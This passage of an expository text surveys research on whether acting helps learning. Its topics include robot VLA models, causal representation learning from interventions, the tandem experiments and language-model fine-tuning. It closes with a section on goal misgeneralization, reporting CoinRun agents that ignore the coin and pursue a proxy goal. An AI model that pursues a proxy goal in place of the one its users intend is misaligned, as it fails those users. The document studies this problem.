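*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with practice for OpenVLA, an open-source model. In a simulator, a robot arm had to put an object on a plate. One version of the model was trained to imitate 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program. The other was trained on 140 demonstrations and then practised with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

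| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 78 | 94 |
| New table | 72 | 84 |
| Strong visual noise | 51 | 67 |
| New object | 45 | 71 |
| New wording | 67 | 89 |
| New starting pose of the arm | 34 | 80 |
| Object moved in mid-task | 29 | 75 |

Practice didn't make the model much less sensitive to changes in appearance. With a new table, the imitator's success rate fell by about 8% from its level in familiar conditions, and the practised model's fell by about 10%. But with a new starting pose, the imitator's success rate fell by more than half and the practised model's by only 15%. Videos of the attempts suggest that this is because the practised model had learned to try again after a missed grasp. The imitator carried on as if it hadn't missed, because the planner's recordings contained no misses. DAgger similarly helped the kart in Ross's experiments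 recover from mistakes.

More demonstrations would probably not have closed the gap, since the imitator stopped improving at about 16,000, but more varied ones might have. The planner's movements were very uniform, and Liu, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that recordings of people could cover more situations. All the tests took place in simulation.

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) repeated the comparison with a stronger imitator, trained more briefly on only 2,000 demonstrations. Its average success in unfamiliar conditions was 62%, compared with 77% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning again helped most with new positions and poses, where success rose from 46% to 82%. Success rose from 60% to 75% in the tests of language and objects, and only from 74% to 76% when the scene looked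 different.

They also tried to combine the two methods. A model that finished its imitation training before practising reached only 69% after a million steps, and still did badly with new positions and poses, at 51%. When the researchers started with the lightly trained model and penalized it early on for departing from the imitator's choices, it reached 77% in the same number of steps, half as many as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed. *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which alternated practice with supervised training, also found better performance on tasks outside the training set.

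The gains on new wording and new objects do not show that practice helped the model understand what the user wants. The practice scenes of Liu, Gao and colleagues contained only one object and one plate. A robot that put whatever it found on the plate would have earned the full reward, so the reward did not favour the intended goal over this proxy. When the test scenes contained two familiar objects, grasp accuracy was 80% for the imitator and 82% for the practised model. Both were well above chance, so the models did use the instruction, but practice had hardly improved the choice of object. The practised model completed the task more often, 75% of the time compared with 62% for the imitator, mainly because it was better at finishing after it had grasped an object.

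The studies of pushing and grasping are even less informative about goals. Bohg and colleagues note that the vast majority of work on interactive perception estimates some physical quantity. A robot can learn a box's weight or a hinge's axis by pushing, but pushing gives it no evidence about whether anyone wants the box moved or the door open.

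## Recovering hidden causes from interventions

De Haan's search for the right mask did worse when each input number mixed the true state with the previous action. An agent that sees only pixels has the same problem on a larger scale, because it must recover the variables before it can work out which causes which. Causal representation learning is the study of when, and from what data, a learner can recover those variables.

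Suppose a learner sees pictures of two balls but is never given their heights, z₁ and z₂. A mixing function g, here the camera, turns the heights into pixels x = g(z₁, z₂). The learner has to find an encoder that turns x back into two numbers. It can't recover the original labels or units, because nothing in the pictures shows which ball comes first or whether the heights are in inches. The encoder is therefore usually considered successful if each learned number tracks one true variable and no other. The hidden variables are identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly meets this standard. If some perfectly fitting models don't meet it, more data of the same kind won't help.

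### Why watching isn't enough

Let the two heights vary independently, each following the same bell curve around zero, and define two new numbers:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. A model that treats u and v as the factors behind the pictures will therefore predict the same pictures with the same frequencies. But in that model, changing u alone moves both balls.

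Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem extends beyond bell curves. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be remixed in infinitely many ways, so that every new factor depends on every old one and the observations stay the same. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data can't determine which set of factors is the original one.

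The theorem covers arbitrary worlds, but real pictures might have structure that favours the right factors. To test this, Locatello and his co-authors trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

Passive data can be enough under stronger assumptions. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) proved this for polynomial mixing functions, provided that each hidden variable can take its full range of values whatever values the others take. In their simulations, the average correlation between learned and true variables was 91% to 99% when the variables were independent, but only 59% to 73% when they influenced one another, which broke the assumption about ranges.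 This exception offers little help here because the variables that matter are causally linked.

### Holding one variable still

Interventions can make up for the missing assumption. The argument of Ahuja and colleagues has two steps, and the first needs only good reconstruction. An encoder turns each picture into a few numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Suppose the mixing function and the decoder are both polynomials of degree two, with a single hidden variable z and a single learned number ẑ. If the decoder rebuilds every pixel perfectly, then for each pixel

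h₀ + h₁ẑ + h₂ẑ² = g₀ + g₁z + g₂z²

With enough pixels, this forces both ẑ and ẑ² to be polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ contained z², ẑ² would contain z⁴, which exceeds degree two. So ẑ must be a multiple of z plus a constant. With several hidden variables, the same reasoning shows that each learned number is a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant.

The second step uses the intervention to undo the weighted sums. Suppose the encoder has learned s = z₁ + z₂ and t = z₁ − z₂. An experimenter fixes the second ball at height 3 and lets the first ball move.

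| z₁ | z₂ | s | t | s − t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Across the pictures, s − t stays constant while s and t both change. Apart from multiples of s − t, every weighted combination of s and t includes z₁ and changes with it. A learner that looks for a constant combination will therefore find s − t, which is 2z₂, the height of the second ball in different units. It doesn't need to know which ball the experimenter fixed, or at what height. Another set of pictures with the first ball fixed would reveal z₁ as s + t. The variables that aren't fixed must keep changing, because if both balls stood still, every combination would be constant.

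The proof doesn't depend on how the variable was fixed. Ahuja and his co-authors note that it also covers pictures that someone selects from a passive collection because they share, for example, a background colour. That person has to know which pictures to select, whereas an agent that keeps a ball in place already knows which pictures it took while doing so.

On simulated polynomial data with six or ten hidden variables, the average correlation was 60% to 80% after the first step and 95% to 100% after the second. For rendered pictures of two balls, which don't follow a polynomial, the method needed more interventions. With one fixed value for each coordinate, the correlation was only 33% to 43%. Five values raised it to between 77% and 88%, and more values added little.

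### What a missing intervention leaves open

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where each observation is a weighted sum of hidden variables, which also affect one another linearly. In its example, two different models fit the same pair of sensor readings, x₁ and x₂. Here e₁ and e₂ are independent noise.

| | Model A | Model B |
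|---|---|---|
| First hidden variable | z₁ = e₁ − z₂ | z₁ = e₁ |
| Second hidden variable | z₂ = e₂ | z₂ = e₂ |
| First reading | x₁ = −2z₁ + 2z₂ | x₁ = −2z₁ + 4z₂ |
| Second reading | x₂ = 2z₁ − z₂ | x₂ = 2z₁ − 3z₂ |

z₂ affects z₁ in model A but not in model B. Both models give the readings x₁ = −2e₁ + 4e₂ and x₂ = 2e₁ − 3e₂, so passive data can't distinguish them. An intervention that makes z₂ fluctuate less doesn't help, because it changes the readings in the same way in both models.

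In both models, z₂ equals x₁ + x₂. They differ only in z₁, which nobody intervened on, and in whether z₂ affects it. Fixing z₁ would distinguish the models, because the readings would then vary in the ratio 2 to −1 under model A and 4 to −3 under model B.

Squires and colleagues prove that, in this linear setting, passive data plus one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover the hidden causes. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from all its usual causes. If each intervention targets a single variable, the worst case requires one for every hidden variable. With weaker interventions, which only change how a variable responds to its causes, a learner can tell which variables lie upstream of which but not which links are direct.

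von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, dropped linearity altogether and didn't tell the learner which variable each intervention had targeted. They still need perfect interventions. If an intervention changes only the noise that drives a variable, the learner can explain everything by treating the independent noises as the hidden variables, with no causal links at all. They also assume that the learner knows how many hidden variables there are. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, don't need this number, and show that at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable is enough to recover the causal diagram under their conditions.

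*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of observations from before and after a random, unknown intervention. Pairs carry more information than two unpaired sets of images, because everything the intervention didn't affect stays the same within a pair. They are also harder to get, since a biologist who destroys a cell to measure it, for example, can't measure the same cell again after a treatment.

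| Result | Mixing function | Interventions needed | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Each variable held at one fixed value | Each variable, up to shift and scale |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear, with linear causal effects | One perfect intervention per variable | Each variable up to scale, and the diagram |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Any smooth and invertible function | One perfect intervention per variable | Each variable up to a change of scale that may be nonlinear, and the diagram |
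| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Any smooth and invertible function | Two different perfect interventions per variable | The same |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Any smooth and invertible function | Before-and-after pairs | The same |

### Learning from an agent's own actions

An agent that acts gets before-and-after pictures as a matter of course, although time passes between them. It also knows what it did, but not necessarily which variables its action affected. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, built a method for this situation. They assume that each hidden variable behaves in one of two ways at every step, depending on whether the agent's action touches it. An unseen switch Iᵢ, which is 0 or 1, selects between the two:

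Iᵢ = fᵢ(action, previous state)

The previous state has to be included because a robot's arm moves a cube only if the cube is in its path.

The two balls show why a switch with only two positions helps. Suppose touching a ball raises its average height from 0 to 1.

| Balls touched | z₁ | z₂ | s = z₁ + z₂ | t = z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
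| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each true height has two possible averages, while s and t each have three. No two-way switch can produce three averages, so the learner can reject s and t without knowing which ball any action touched.

This only works if every switch changes position and no two switches always agree or always disagree. With n different actions, each variable's switch has a pattern of n zeros and ones. Excluding the two constant patterns, and counting each remaining pattern and its opposite as one, leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 usable patterns. Four actions can therefore be enough for seven variables, and five for 15. K variables need at least ⌊log₂K⌋ + 2 actions, or more if the effects of an action depend on the situation. In a simple test with coloured tiles, Lippe and colleagues confirmed that four actions were enough for six variables and five for nine.

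They also tested BISCUIT in two simulators, one of a three-fingered robot handling a cube and one of a kitchen. The kitchen had 18 hidden variables, such as the position of a plate and whether the stove was on, and an agent in it picked possible actions at random. They measured R², the share of each variable's variation that the matching learned number explains. BISCUIT averaged 0.97 with the robot and 0.96 in the kitchen, while the best scores among three earlier methods were 0.32 and 0.63, respectively.

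In the kitchen, the method had trouble separating the plate from the egg, probably because they could never occupy the same place and the agent could pick up only one at a time. It separated most other variables well enough to draw a raw egg in a pan over a lit burner, which never occurs in the simulator because eggs there cook instantly. The robot test suited the method somewhat, since the researchers had made objects change colour when touched. But the method also handled the force of a collision, which isn't binary. The training loss contains no reward, so even a perfect score would not show which of the 18 variables the agent should care about.

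### Fewer interventions and limited data

Because one action can affect several variables, the number of actions needed can grow much more slowly than the number of variables. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves a similar result for linear models without using a sequence of time steps. About log d interventions are enough for d hidden variables, even if the learner doesn't know which variables each one targeted. For every pair of variables, some intervention must target the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Thirteen interventions with well-spread targets can meet this condition for 1,000 variables, whereas up to 1,000 might be needed if each targeted a single variable. No method could do substantially better, because about log d interventions are necessary even when the learner observes all the variables directly.

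The recovery only works if each intervention holds all its targets constant. The learner also needs data at two levels of background noise, and the ratio between the levels has to differ from one variable to the next.

Identifiability theorems assume unlimited data, and until recently almost nobody had worked out how quickly errors shrink as data grows. According to Lee and colleagues, the only earlier error bound for causal representation learning shrinks with the number of samples n as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. That bound covers only interventions on single variables, whereas Lee and colleagues allow interventions on several variables at once. They give finite-sample guarantees for recovering the causal diagram, the mixing function and the unknown intervention targets.

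Many real interventions don't hold anything constant. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, give the example of RNA interference, which weakens a gene's activity without cutting it off from its usual causes. They also object to theorems that need two interventions per variable, because a learner that knows which two datasets share a target effectively knows the targets already, apart from their names. Under their own theorem, a learner can recover the whole diagram from weak interventions on several unknown variables at once, with any smooth and invertible mixing function. However, some variables stay mixed with certain of their direct causes, and the learner needs many environments, at least 30 for ten variables in a simple chain.

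Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, compared interventions with extra passive data. Their agent worked from images, but its task was easier because the researchers had labelled the variables in advance and it only had to find the causal arrows. In a simulated domino scene, the agent recovered the true causal diagram with 1,800 additional records from interventions. With 1,800 or even 3,600 additional passive records, six arrows still had no direction. Choosing the most informative targets saved no data compared with intervening on each variable in turn, so the benefit came from intervening rather than from the choice of targets. The method was much less accurate on harder scenes, with nine errors in its diagram for a scene with a spring.

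### Having interventions and using them

A learner can have interventional data and still use it poorly. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) shows this with points arranged like the blades of a windmill. One hidden variable, A, determines which blade a point lies on, and another, B, determines its distance from the centre. In passive data, A causes B and the two are always equal. The distance is easier for a network to detect than the blade, so the network can predict A from B.

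The researchers trained a network on 39,600 passive examples and 400 in which a coin flip set B. The network predicted A correctly in 99.97% of passive cases but only 58.56% of interventional ones. Always guessing the more common value of A would have been right about 60% of the time. Giving the interventional examples as much weight as the passive ones raised accuracy on interventional cases to 68.65% and lowered it on passive cases to 93.24%.

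Under the intervention, A and B are independent, but the network's features for A still depended strongly on B. Sreekumar and Boddeti therefore added a penalty for this dependence on the interventional examples only. They report that the penalty made networks more robust than ordinary training did on the synthetic data, facial attributes and toxic text. For linear models, they prove that enforcing independence reduces errors under intervention if a large enough share of the training data is interventional.

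The penalty requires the designer to know which variable was the target and what normally causes it. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, warn that enforcing the wrong independence can make a network discard information it needs. They propose testing several candidate structures during training and favouring the one whose independence constraint the network can satisfy while still predicting well.

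### From theorems to a real camera

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a physical device that met nearly all of the theorems' assumptions. A camera points down a tunnel at a coloured lamp through two rotating polarizing filters. The hidden variables are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters, and the researchers could set all five. A network trained on the true settings could predict them from the pictures, so the pictures contained enough information to recover the hidden variables.

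None of the three methods recovered all the variables. A contrastive method, which learns by comparing passive data with data from an intervention on each variable, reached an average correlation of 0.29 on real pictures and 0.89 on noise-free simulated pictures of the same tunnel. Camera noise and flickering light, which its theory leaves out, therefore probably explain its failure on the real pictures. CITRIS, an earlier method by Lippe and others that receives the target of every intervention, had an R² of 0.09 on the real pictures and 0.12 on the simulated ones. A third method, which compared pictures with other sensor readings, found the colours but confused the filter angles in both cases. Noise can't fully explain the failures of these last two methods, and Gamella and colleagues suspect that training problems contributed.

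The tunnel experiments didn't include BISCUIT, whose high scores all come from simulations. CITRIS had also done well on complex simulated scenes before it failed in the tunnel, so BISCUIT's scores are weak evidence of how well it would work on images from real cameras.

Outside a laboratory, an agent would also be able to intervene on fewer variables. A kitchen robot can switch on the stove but can't change the daylight, and if daylight affects other things in the kitchen, the robot may face the kind of ambiguity that surrounded z₁ in Squires and colleagues' example. But Ahuja and colleagues' argument works for one variable at a time, so the robot can still recover any variable it manages to hold still, provided that everything else keeps varying.

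A learner can tell hidden causes apart even when each intervention moves several of them, as long as the combinations differ. It has trouble separating variables that always move together. In the robot test, the cube's position, rotation and speed always responded to the same touches, so Lippe and colleagues counted them as a single variable. This does no harm until something else separates them. For example, a robot that has only moved an egg by carrying its plate may learn to track the plate instead of the egg, and will then look in the wrong place once somebody takes the egg off.

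A model can recover the right variables and still make wrong predictions about new actions. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress that two models can agree on every condition in the data and disagree on others, and they work out when agreement must extend to new conditions. For example, a robot that has tried each of two switches separately can predict what both will do together only if it has grounds to assume that their effects don't interact. If it can press both, that is the quickest way to find out what they do together.

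## Does it matter who chose the data?

One robot presses two switches and records what happens, and a second robot studies the record without acting. Both robots have the same information, so if the first learns more, the benefit must come from having controlled which data were collected. Psychologists call this setup a yoked design. Most comparisons between acting and watching also change the data, so they can't isolate the effect of control.

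### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963, Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, which the kittens spent in pairs inside a lit carousel. One kitten walked freely while a mechanism carried the other in step with it, so both had much the same view. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over a shallow drop on one side and a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the carried kittens showed no sign of doing so. In a 1970 follow-up, kittens walked with only one eye open and rode with only the other open. They later passed the test with the eye they had used for walking and failed it with the other.

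Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988, Walk and colleagues let passenger kittens watch toy cars racing round a track, and these kittens learned to judge depth without walking. The original passengers may therefore have failed because they paid little attention to a view they couldn't affect. The follow-up shows that riding hadn't simply made the kittens timid, but it doesn't rule out inattention, which could have set in whenever they rode.

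### People who choose their own experiments

Experiments on human causal learning have produced similar disputes. In one, undergraduates had to find out which of four coloured lights switched on which others. Half of them pressed buttons to turn on lights, and could cover a light with a bucket to take it out of the circuit. Each student in the second group watched an animation of one partner's choices and their results. Students who chose for themselves answered all 12 questions about a circuit correctly 54% of the time, compared with 29% for those who watched. In another version, the second group pressed the buttons too, but followed instructions that reproduced a partner's choices. They answered every question correctly 20% of the time, compared with 49% for the students who chose, so pressing buttons doesn't explain the advantage.

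In a third version, everyone watched the same 40 interventions, in one of two orders. In the first, students saw which lights came on together, and then saw the tests that distinguish between the remaining explanations. The other order was random. Students answered every question correctly for 85% of the circuits they saw in the first order and 60% of those they saw in the random order. A watcher can apparently get some of the benefit of choosing the interventions if the order makes the point of each test clear.

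Lagnado and Sloman (2004), in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, explain the advantage differently. In their experiments, people who intervened on a causal chain identified it more often than people who only observed it, and differences in information didn't account for this. They concluded that intervening gives people a timing cue, since whatever changes just after someone presses a button is probably an effect of the press. People who press on instruction also have this cue, and the study found no difference between them and people who chose. But fewer than 20% of either group succeeded at that task, which left little room for a difference to appear.

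McCormack and colleagues (2016) tried the yoked design with children aged five to eight. The children had to choose which picture showed how a box with three spinning shapes worked. Shape A either drove both of the others (a common cause) or drove B, which drove C (a chain). The children could spin a shape, or stop one shape and then spin another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

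| Group | Chain | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their own interventions | 55.7 | 75.7 |
| Carried out another child's choices | 48.6 | 80.0 |
| Watched another child's choices | 45.7 | 65.7 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, but with 70 children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of ten percentage points. McCormack and colleagues also scored each sequence of interventions by how much uncertainty it removed, allowing for some forgetting. Higher-scoring sequences went with more correct answers on the chain, but only among children who had chosen their own interventions. The researchers suggest that choosing may help children test their own ideas, but that the effort of choosing may cancel out the benefit.

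Whether choosing the data helps also depends on the task. Markant and Gureckis, in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, compared people who selected examples of a category with partners who saw the same sequence, and found that the difference between the groups depended on the structure of the problem. In simulated worlds with realistic physics, people who could move objects judged masses and forces more accurately than people who only watched, but they only sometimes did better than people who watched replays of their interactions.

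### Two networks with the same data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modelled an experiment on Held and Hein's using two neural networks. Both networks process every example in the same way, so inattention can't explain a gap between them. Each network estimates the value Q(s, a) of every action a in a state s, which is the future reward the agent can expect after taking a in s. The active agent plays a game, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. Both networks then train on identical batches of that experience, in the same order, and differ only in their random starting weights. The researchers test the passive network by letting it play, but it never learns from those games.

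Ostrovski and colleagues ran this tandem experiment on 57 Atari games. The passive network generally failed to learn from data that were sufficient for the active network. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but less similar values to other actions. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in over 75% of states on average.

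A "forked" version removed even the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained an agent, copied it, froze the original, and kept training the copy on the original's play. The copy's data therefore came from a policy identical to its own starting policy, but its performance still decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games.

### Separating three possible causes

The first possible cause was bootstrapping, in which a network learns partly from its own estimates. After each step, training moves the value of the chosen action towards

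r + γ Q̄(s′, a*)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a* is the action the network values most in that state, Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the network, and γ is a discount on later rewards. If one estimate is too high, it can push up the estimates for earlier states. In about 12 of the 57 games, some of the passive network's values did climb far too high.

Ostrovski and colleagues therefore used the active network's estimates in the passive network's targets, so that both networks trained on the same examples with the same targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values overall, but most of the performance gap remained. In the forked version, a copy's performance collapsed even when it learned without bootstrapping, directly from the total rewards that followed each action. So bootstrapping makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it.

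The remaining two causes, the data distribution and function approximation, work together. An active agent seldom takes actions it estimates to be poor, so its data contain little evidence about them, and its neural network estimates their values by generalizing from other examples. The table shows the results of changing the data or the networks. The researchers varied network width and depth on simple control tasks rather than Atari games.

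| Change | Result for the passive network |
|---|---|
| The active agent takes more random actions | Smaller gap |
| The game sometimes ignores an action and repeats the last one | No substantial change |
| The passive network trains on a larger store of past play | Smaller gap, but it still falls behind |
| The passive network trains more on the same data | Worse play |
| Both networks are wider | Smaller gap |
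| Both networks are deeper | Larger gap |
| Only the last layer trains passively, and the active network supplies the rest | No gap |

Random actions by the active agent helped because they gave the passive network evidence about actions the agent would otherwise avoid, which randomness in the game did not provide. The effect of extra training rules out too little training as the passive network's problem.

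In another test, both agents played, and the second agent trained on a mixture of its own experience and the first agent's. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the data came from the second agent, and disappeared when half did.

An invented example shows how a small share of data from the network's own play can have a large effect. Suppose that in some state dodging is worth 10 points and waiting is worth 4, and the active agent dodges 990 times out of 1,000. The passive network estimates the value of dodging correctly but estimates waiting at 11. This mistake adds only 0.01 × 7² = 0.49 to its average squared error, so training does little to correct it. But when the network plays, it waits every time. If a tenth of the data came from its own play, 109 of every 1,000 examples would involve waiting, and the same mistake would add 5.3 to the error. If half the data did, the mistake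 would add 24.7.

### Too little evidence or misleading evidence

Acting corrects the agent's estimate of the value of waiting because the agent keeps choosing to wait and receiving less than it predicted. This is different from removing a confounder. In the tandem experiment, the active agent chooses using the screen and a random-number generator, and the passive network sees the same screen. Nothing hidden affects both the action and the score, so the records of each action are accurate, but there are too few records of some actions. The shorts record, by contrast, has plenty of days of each kind but lacks the weather column needed to make the comparison fair.

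Anyone can remove confounding by randomizing the action and sharing the results. But to correct a learner's overestimate of an action's value, someone has to try the action in the states where that learner overvalues it. Letting the learner act is an easy way to find those states, because its mistakes determine where it goes. An underestimate is harder to correct, because the learner avoids the action unless it explores.

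Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless the designer adds strong constraints, and that an agent usually needs some experience of its own. Very large datasets may be an exception. Agarwal and colleagues had successfully trained agents on all 200 million steps of another agent's training, whereas the standard tandem networks learned from only the latest million. Ostrovski and colleagues think the size of the dataset explains the different results. Both tandem networks received the true game score, so the experiment tests only whether acting makes an agent more competent at a given goal.

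### Language models that learn from their own answers

Developers of language models must also decide whose behaviour a model should learn from. Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning applied to answers from people or other models. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes the answers, and a program or judge scores them. The two methods differ in their data, training objective and feedback.

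*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites several comparisons in which models trained by reinforcement generalized better to unfamiliar problems than models trained on supplied answers. Comparing the two methods can't show which of the three differences between them caused the improvement. With robot models, for instance, practice produced examples of recovering from missed grasps, which the demonstrations had lacked, but it also added a reward.

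Researchers have had more success separating the causes of forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and trained the robot model OpenVLA to pick up a can. They used either reinforcement learning, with a reward based only on whether the model succeeded, or training on supplied answers. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared models that were equally good at the new task. Those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge and programming, while those trained on supplied answers lost a substantial part of theirs. The difference was largest when the new task was mathematics.

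The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones:

E_x[KL(π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

Here x is a prompt from the new task, π₀ is the original model, and π is the trained model. A curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

The image experiment also shows why training a model on its own correct answers keeps it close to the original model. The network was shown a handwritten digit and could name any digit of the same parity, so "8" was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. Suppose the network initially answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with probability 0.1 and an odd digit otherwise. Six out of seven of its correct answers are then "4", and rewarding correct answers keeps "4" more likely than "8". A teacher who labels every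 even digit "8" is also correct, but training on those labels changes the network much more than the task requires.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement was necessary. They gave a supervised learner the correct labels that required the smallest possible change, and it forgot even less than the network trained by reinforcement. Another supervised learner, trained on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement, matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. So the data explain this gap better than the algorithm does, and a learner can get the benefit from data it didn't generate, as long as the answers are close to those it would already give.

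Lai and colleagues also found in 2025 that reinforcement causes less forgetting, but they suggested that this is because it uses negative examples. Reinforcement makes wrong answers less likely as well as making right ones more likely, while supervised training uses only right answers. To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods that used either the model's current answers or fixed data, with or without negative examples. The methods that used current answers caused less forgetting, including the one without negative examples. This is good evidence against Lai and colleagues' explanation, at least for models of this size.

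*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised training across several models and tasks. The supervised training used answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so good answers from a capable model did not prevent the forgetting.

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the supervised objective and changed the data. Its models, with seven or eight billion parameters, learned a series of tasks while rehearsing some of their own outputs. In the hardest case, ordinary training lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.93 points. The drop was 0.65 points with a rehearsal budget of 10% and 2.29 points with a budget of 1%. On all three models tested, the method caused 42% to 46% less forgetting than well-tuned ordinary rehearsal.

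The paper attributes the benefit to the outputs being the model's own, not just to their quality. But rehearsing low-scoring outputs was consistently worse than ordinary rehearsal. If those outputs also came from the model, quality must have mattered too. Shenfeld's reinforcement learners likewise used feedback to select good answers from their own.

Staying close to the original model is useful if that model behaves well. If it already favours a proxy goal that earns the same reward as the intended one, training on its own successful answers would tend to preserve the proxy, much as it preserves the preference for "4".

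### Learning from consequences without a reward

An agent can also learn from its own actions when nobody scores them. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for language-model agents that use websites and software tools, where a reliable reward is often missing. For example, a website may accept a form without indicating whether every field is correct.

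The method starts with recordings of an expert. In each recorded state, the agent proposes several actions that differ from the expert's, carries them out and records the state that follows each one. On a flight-booking site, for example, it might enter an invalid date and get an error message. These records can outnumber the expert's by up to ten to one.

Zhang and colleagues use the records in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the model first learns to predict what each action led to, by minimizing

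L = −Σ log p(sᵢʲ | sᵢ, aᵢʲ)

where aᵢʲ is the agent's j-th alternative action in state sᵢ and sᵢʲ is the state that followed. The same model then learns to imitate the expert, so whatever it has learned about the site can influence its choices. In self-reflection, the model compares the results of its own actions with those of the expert's and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

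Both methods did better than imitation alone in eight environments, including web navigation, tool use and planning, and improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. They matched or beat imitation with half as much expert data or less. Where a reward was available, agents trained with these methods also did better after subsequent reinforcement learning than agents that had only imitated.

Reward can't explain the gain over imitation, because neither method used it. The agent received both new data about the consequences of actions and a new objective for learning from that data. World modelling and self-reflection both helped despite using different objectives, which suggests that the new data were important. But another model could train on the same records, so the gain doesn't show that an agent has to choose the actions itself. The actions also all start from states the expert visited, so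 the agent sees only the first step off the expert's path. DAgger collects states from the learner's whole run, but it needs an expert to label them.

The new records are evidence about what actions do, but the agent still depends on the expert's choices for evidence about what the user wants. If the cheapest flight was also the earliest in every demonstration, the agent could learn exactly how the booking site works and still buy the wrong ticket when the cheapest flight isn't the earliest.

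## Why agents that act for themselves still learn the wrong goal

The standard demonstrations of goal misgeneralization come from reinforcement learners, not imitators. These agents generated all their own training data and became good at their tasks, but still learned the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues trained such agents on CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the episode. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

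Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, and their agents also ran to the end of the level. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agents' scores, so they had probably collected coins by accident. Langosco's agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they may not have ignored it completely.

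In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line was in a random place each time, so the agent couldn't rely on its position. When the agent was then put in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and the training was consistent with both goals.

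Both experiments show that acting isn't enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Neither included a passive learner, so they can't show whether acting makes it more or less likely.

### Why more practice doesn't help

Suppose the designer of CoinRun wants the agent to get the coin, and the proxy goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level. The table shows the reward for an episode if the game rewarded one goal or the other, assuming that the agent can't reach the end of an ordinary level without touching the coin.

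| Episode | Game pays for the coin | Game pays for the end |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, agent gets there | 10 | 10 |
| Coin at the end, agent dies or gets stuck | 0 | 0 |
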